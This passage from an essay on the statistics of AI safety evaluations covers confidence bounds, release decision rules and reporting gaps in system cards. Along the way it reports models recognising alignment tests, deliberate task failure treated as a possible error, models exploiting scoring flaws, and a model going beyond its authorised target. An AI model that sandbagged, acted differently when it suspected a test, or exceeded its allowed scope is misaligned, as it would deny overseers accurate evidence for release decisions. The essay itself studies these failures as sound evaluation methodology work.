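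More tasks make most of these errors less likely. With 200 tasks, the exact test rules out 50% at 87 or fewer successes, and a model with a true success rate of 35% passes more than 99% of the time. But if the evaluator only checks whether the score is below 50%, a model exactly at the threshold still passes about 47% of the time, and adding tasks will not lower that chance.

### Safety margins and early warnings

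A safety margin is a gap between the threshold and the highest score that counts as clearance. The exact test has a built-in margin that shrinks as sampling error falls, from 25 percentage points with 20 tasks to 6.5 points with 200.

Some policies might use a fixed margin, such as clearing any model that scores 40% or less, because it is easier to explain. The protection this gives depends on the number of tasks. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the 50% threshold would be cleared 25% of the time with 20 tasks and 0.3% of the time with 200.

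An early-warning threshold allows for a model becoming more capable after the test, through better tools or further training. In its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind planned to run early-warning evaluations often enough to alert it before a model reached a critical level of capability. Suppose a developer thinks success rates could rise by up to 20 points before the next round of testing. If 50% is dangerous, the warning level should be 30%. Ruling out 30% with 20 tasks requires 2 or fewer successes, and a model with a true rate of 20% would score that low only 21% of the time.

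With so many false alarms, the response to a warning has to be easy enough that the developer will carry it out. For example, the developer could do more testing or prepare safeguards early. OpenAI's August pause on some of its work on Astra was a response of this kind, based on expert assessments and only a few days of internal evaluations.

### Weighing the two errors

The margin needed depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Kaur derives it from a standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the lower expected loss.

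Suppose a model is either dangerous or acceptable. If the developer releases it, the expected cost is the probability that it is dangerous times the cost of releasing a dangerous model. If the developer holds it back, the expected cost is the probability that it is acceptable times the cost of a needless delay. Let L be the cost of a dangerous release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost, or at least no higher, if

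odds that the model is dangerous ≤ 1/L.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. The developer should therefore release the model only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, a test result justifies release only if it is at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If the developer starts with only a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 9 and a factor of about 11 is enough.

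For the 20 tasks, suppose a dangerous model has a success rate of 60% and an acceptable one 35%. The likelihood ratio after k successes is

(0.60/0.35)ᵏ × (0.40/0.65)²⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Successes in 20 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 274 to 1 for acceptable |
| 5 | 98 to 1 for acceptable |
| 7 | 13 to 1 for acceptable |
| 9 | 1.6 to 1 for acceptable |
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 for dangerous |
| 14 | 103 to 1 for dangerous |

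With a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the developer should release the model only if the test yields 4 or fewer successes. A result of 5 narrowly misses the standard for release.

### Are the costs and odds too uncertain to use?

One objection is that nobody knows these numbers. People disagree about the prior odds and about how to compare a possible pandemic with a product delay, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose low prior odds. A fixed 5% error rate seems more objective because it requires neither prior odds nor a comparison of harms.

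But a fixed rule also implies a judgement about how bad each error is. With the same two success rates and even prior odds, clearing a model at 5 successes but not at 6 makes sense only if a dangerous release is between 35 and 98 times as bad as a needless delay. Clearing whenever the score is below 50% implies that the two errors are about equally bad. Clearing at up to 14 successes implies that a needless delay is more than 100 times as bad as releasing a dangerous model, which I doubt any developer would defend in public.

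The objection still partly holds, because the implied ratio is not unique. If "dangerous" means a success rate of 50% instead of 60%, clearing at 5 successes but not at 6 implies a cost ratio of only about 5 to 9. A fixed error rate commits the evaluator to some combination of costs, prior odds and candidate rates, but readers have to work out which.

When a model never misbehaves in testing, disagreements about how bad each wrong decision would be, and about the odds that the model is dangerous, also matter less than one might expect. The table shows how many trials without misbehaviour a developer needs before releasing a model, assuming that a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.5%.

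| Cost ratio | 10% prior probability of danger | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 458 | 894 |
| 100 | 478 | 915 | 1,351 |
| 1,000 | 936 | 1,372 | 1,808 |

Each tenfold increase in the cost ratio adds about 457 trials, because the evidence from independent trials multiplies. Lowering both harm rates tenfold multiplies every number in the table by about ten. People who disagree about the cost ratio by a factor of 100 may therefore be able to settle on the stricter figure and run the extra trials, but resolving a disagreement about the acceptable harm rate this way takes far more trials. The top left entry in the table is only 21 trials, so a developer that chooses both the cost ratio and the harm rates favourably hardly has to test at all. Someone other than the developer should therefore set these values, or the developer should report the verdict for a range of them.

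### Errors that more trials do not remove

These calculations assume that the test measures the danger it is meant to measure. It can fail to do so in several ways, and running it more times does not correct the error.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI cites tests on AISI's simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when its software condensed earlier parts of a long task to keep the relevant information available. OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when testing stops.

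Using tasks to improve elicitation leaves fewer for the final test, which makes its result less precise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. An evaluator with 100 tasks might then have 25 left, and would need a score of 28% or less to rule out a rate of 50%, compared with 41% or less if all 100 were used for the test. The network notes that the right split depends on how many tasks there are, so an evaluator with few tasks may do better to tune on public tasks and keep private ones for the final test.

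A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but 52% of its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Newer models show more of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that test awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect on the model's behaviour, which readers would need to correct the results.

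The test may also differ from real use in other ways. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding no harmful responses to one kind of prompt puts no upper limit on the harm rate for another kind unless there is some reason to think the two rates are linked. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers send.

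Finally, the score may not reflect how dangerous the model is. A model can look more capable than it is if it exploits flaws in the scoring or finds the answers online, and less capable if tasks are broken or it refuses them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the version tested. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, asked the model for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. An early version without OpenAI's separate biological filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Both versions had the same underlying model, so the difference in refusal rates did not reflect a change in capability.

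### Widening the conclusion

An evaluator can show how much each possible error matters by recalculating the upper confidence bound under a stated assumption. Suppose one model succeeds at 5 of 20 tasks, the most that would still rule out a success rate of 50%, and another succeeds at none of them.

| Assumption | Calculation | Upper bound, 5 successes | Upper bound, no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
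| The test is sound | Exact 95% bound | 46% | 14% |
| Three failed tasks were broken | Remove them, leaving 17 | 52% | 16% |
| A fifth of real attacks are unlike the tasks | 0.8 × bound + 0.2 | 56% | 31% |
| The model failed four tasks on purpose | Count them as successes | 65% | 40% |
| Better elicitation would raise the rate by 59% | 1.59 × bound | 72% | 22% |

Any one of these errors would overturn the clearance of the first model but not the second. Applying all four to the second model would raise its bound to about 79%, so an evaluator who always assumes the worst would clear almost no models. It is more useful to report each adjustment separately, with the evidence for it, and then fix the problems that would change the verdict. Checking whether the tasks work, for example, takes much less effort than building new ones.

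The adjusted bounds hold with 95% confidence only if the assumption is right. The 59% figure is the largest gain in one set of tests, and a better method might gain more.

Systematic error also limits how strongly any result can support release. Let v be the probability that the procedure would miss a dangerous model however many trials the evaluator ran. A dangerous model then passes with probability at least v, so a pass can multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by at most 1/v. If v is 10%, the limit is a factor of 10. A developer that starts with even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one could never justify release on this evidence.

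The effect is more severe in Kaur's example. A run of 915 clean trials is 100 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but it is unlikely at either rate, with probabilities of about 1% and 0.01%. If there is even a 1% chance that the test cannot detect the behaviour at all, that possibility explains the clean run about as well as the lower harm rate does, and the evidence for the lower rate falls from 100:1 to about 2:1. The evaluator should therefore spend part of the budget on positive controls. Showing with 95% confidence that a procedure misses a model known to be dangerous at most 1% of the time takes 299 control runs without a miss.

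### Decisions in recent system cards

Developers' latest reports use several forms of verdict. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI determined in the GPT-6.2 card that both versions, Astra and Sol, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. Only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra had changed from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets" in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies the September verdict with the phrase "with the right tools and access", which makes it a claim about what the model can do under strong elicitation.

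The verdicts "meets", "does not reach" and "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof in different places. "Does not reach" can mean that the evaluator ruled the capability out or only that the evaluator failed to find it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached CB-2, one of its thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Readers need to know how much uncertainty would have led to the opposite verdict.

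OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests behind each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". The distinction matters for small tests such as Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of it as exploratory, with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, the exact 95% interval would run from 48% to 89%, and it would be wider if results from the same academic were alike. An interval that wide is acceptable for exploring what a model can do, but far too imprecise for most threshold decisions.

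Readers also need the sample sizes behind Anthropic's figures on test awareness. The rise from 36% to 43% would be statistically significant only with about 370 or more independent transcripts per model. With far fewer, a difference this large could arise by chance.

Kaur's audit covered nine reports dated from 2023 to May 2025, three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Only one result in those reports came with exact counts. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra gives exact counts for several kinds of misbehaviour, so practice has improved in at least one respect.

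Cards also change after publication. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the Astra card's change log that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to check which version of each test produced each model's score.

### What official guidance asks for

An appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for evaluations. According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (another evaluator can obtain the same result). These are the right goals, but a test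 with 20 tasks can meet all three and still be too small to support a decision.

The network's own guidance for outside evaluators is more specific about statistics. It recommends that they use power analysis where possible to choose the number of tasks, run several trials per task, and report standard errors or intervals. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments before testing starts. It refers to NIST AI 800-2, the US standards institute's guidance on automated evaluations, for much of the detail. It also takes the aims of comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled cost from that document.

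However, the network's guidance does not cover studies of uplift, studies of models' tendencies to misbehave, or the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow it fully and still have no rule for turning a score into a decision.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by members of the AAIMES Network, comes closer. It recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals in almost all evaluations and disclose their relationship with the developer. For a score of 83 out of 100, it gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson method. It makes the common mistake of describing this interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions. The interval is meant to contain the true rate. A repeat score has its own sampling error, so it would fall inside the first interval only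 about 83% of the time.

The post also warns against publishing everything, because dangerous questions could help attackers and public questions can end up in the training data of later models. The AAIMES Network suggests giving the public a general description, sharing more with governments and other trusted bodies, and giving developers the detailed findings they need to fix problems. These risks don't justify withholding the number of trials or the interval, which would rarely help an attacker.

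Developers and researchers have also proposed reporting standards. OpenAI wants evaluators to state the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as cheating and refusals. Its list does not mention confidence intervals. Kaur's template has 22 entries, including the number of trials, the correlation between them, the upper confidence bound, and the costs and prior odds used in the decision, but no separate entry for the budget or cheating. An evaluator needs both lists, or a shorter one that combines them.

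### A short checklist, applied to one claim

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. The table compares what a report should state with what that passage provides.

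| A report must state | The 0% claim |
|---|---|
| The estimand and the type of claim | The share of cases in which a model exceeds its scope, compared with an older model |
| The exact system tested | GPT-5.6 Sol had no production safeguards; Astra's configuration is unclear |
| The number of tasks, and of trials per task | Not given |
| The number of events and a confidence interval | Two percentages, with no counts or intervals |
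| The threshold, the decision rule and the costs behind it | None; the result supports a general claim that Astra is better aligned |
| Elicitation, instructions and budget | The tasks were difficult or impossible; no further detail |
| Checks for test recognition, grading errors and broken tasks | Not given |
| Who ran the test and what they stand to gain | OpenAI, on its own product |

An announcement doesn't need all the detail of a full report, but adding the counts would take one line, and many more people read announcements than system cards. The system card does have a section on a similar test, in which Astra declined to attack a decoy planted among hard hacking problems.

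The missing counts matter more for the claim that Astra's rate is close to zero than for the claim that Astra exceeds its scope less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten independent runs of each model could show the difference between them, since a result of 0 events against 5 has a one-sided p-value of 1.6%. They would not show that Astra's rate is close to zero, because no events in 10 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 26%. No events in 1,000 runs would lower that bound to 0.3%. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because 4 events in 1,000 would also appear as 0%, with an upper bound of 0.9%.

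The configuration could matter even more. If Astra had production safeguards and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, some or all of the improvement might come from the safeguards. The instructions matter too. In AISI's separate test, Astra went outside its scope in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention internet access.

If OpenAI had run Astra 200 times without safeguards and seen no events, it could have written: "In 200 independent runs without production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Its rate of doing so on tasks like these is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. In an outside test with different instructions, the rate was 12%."
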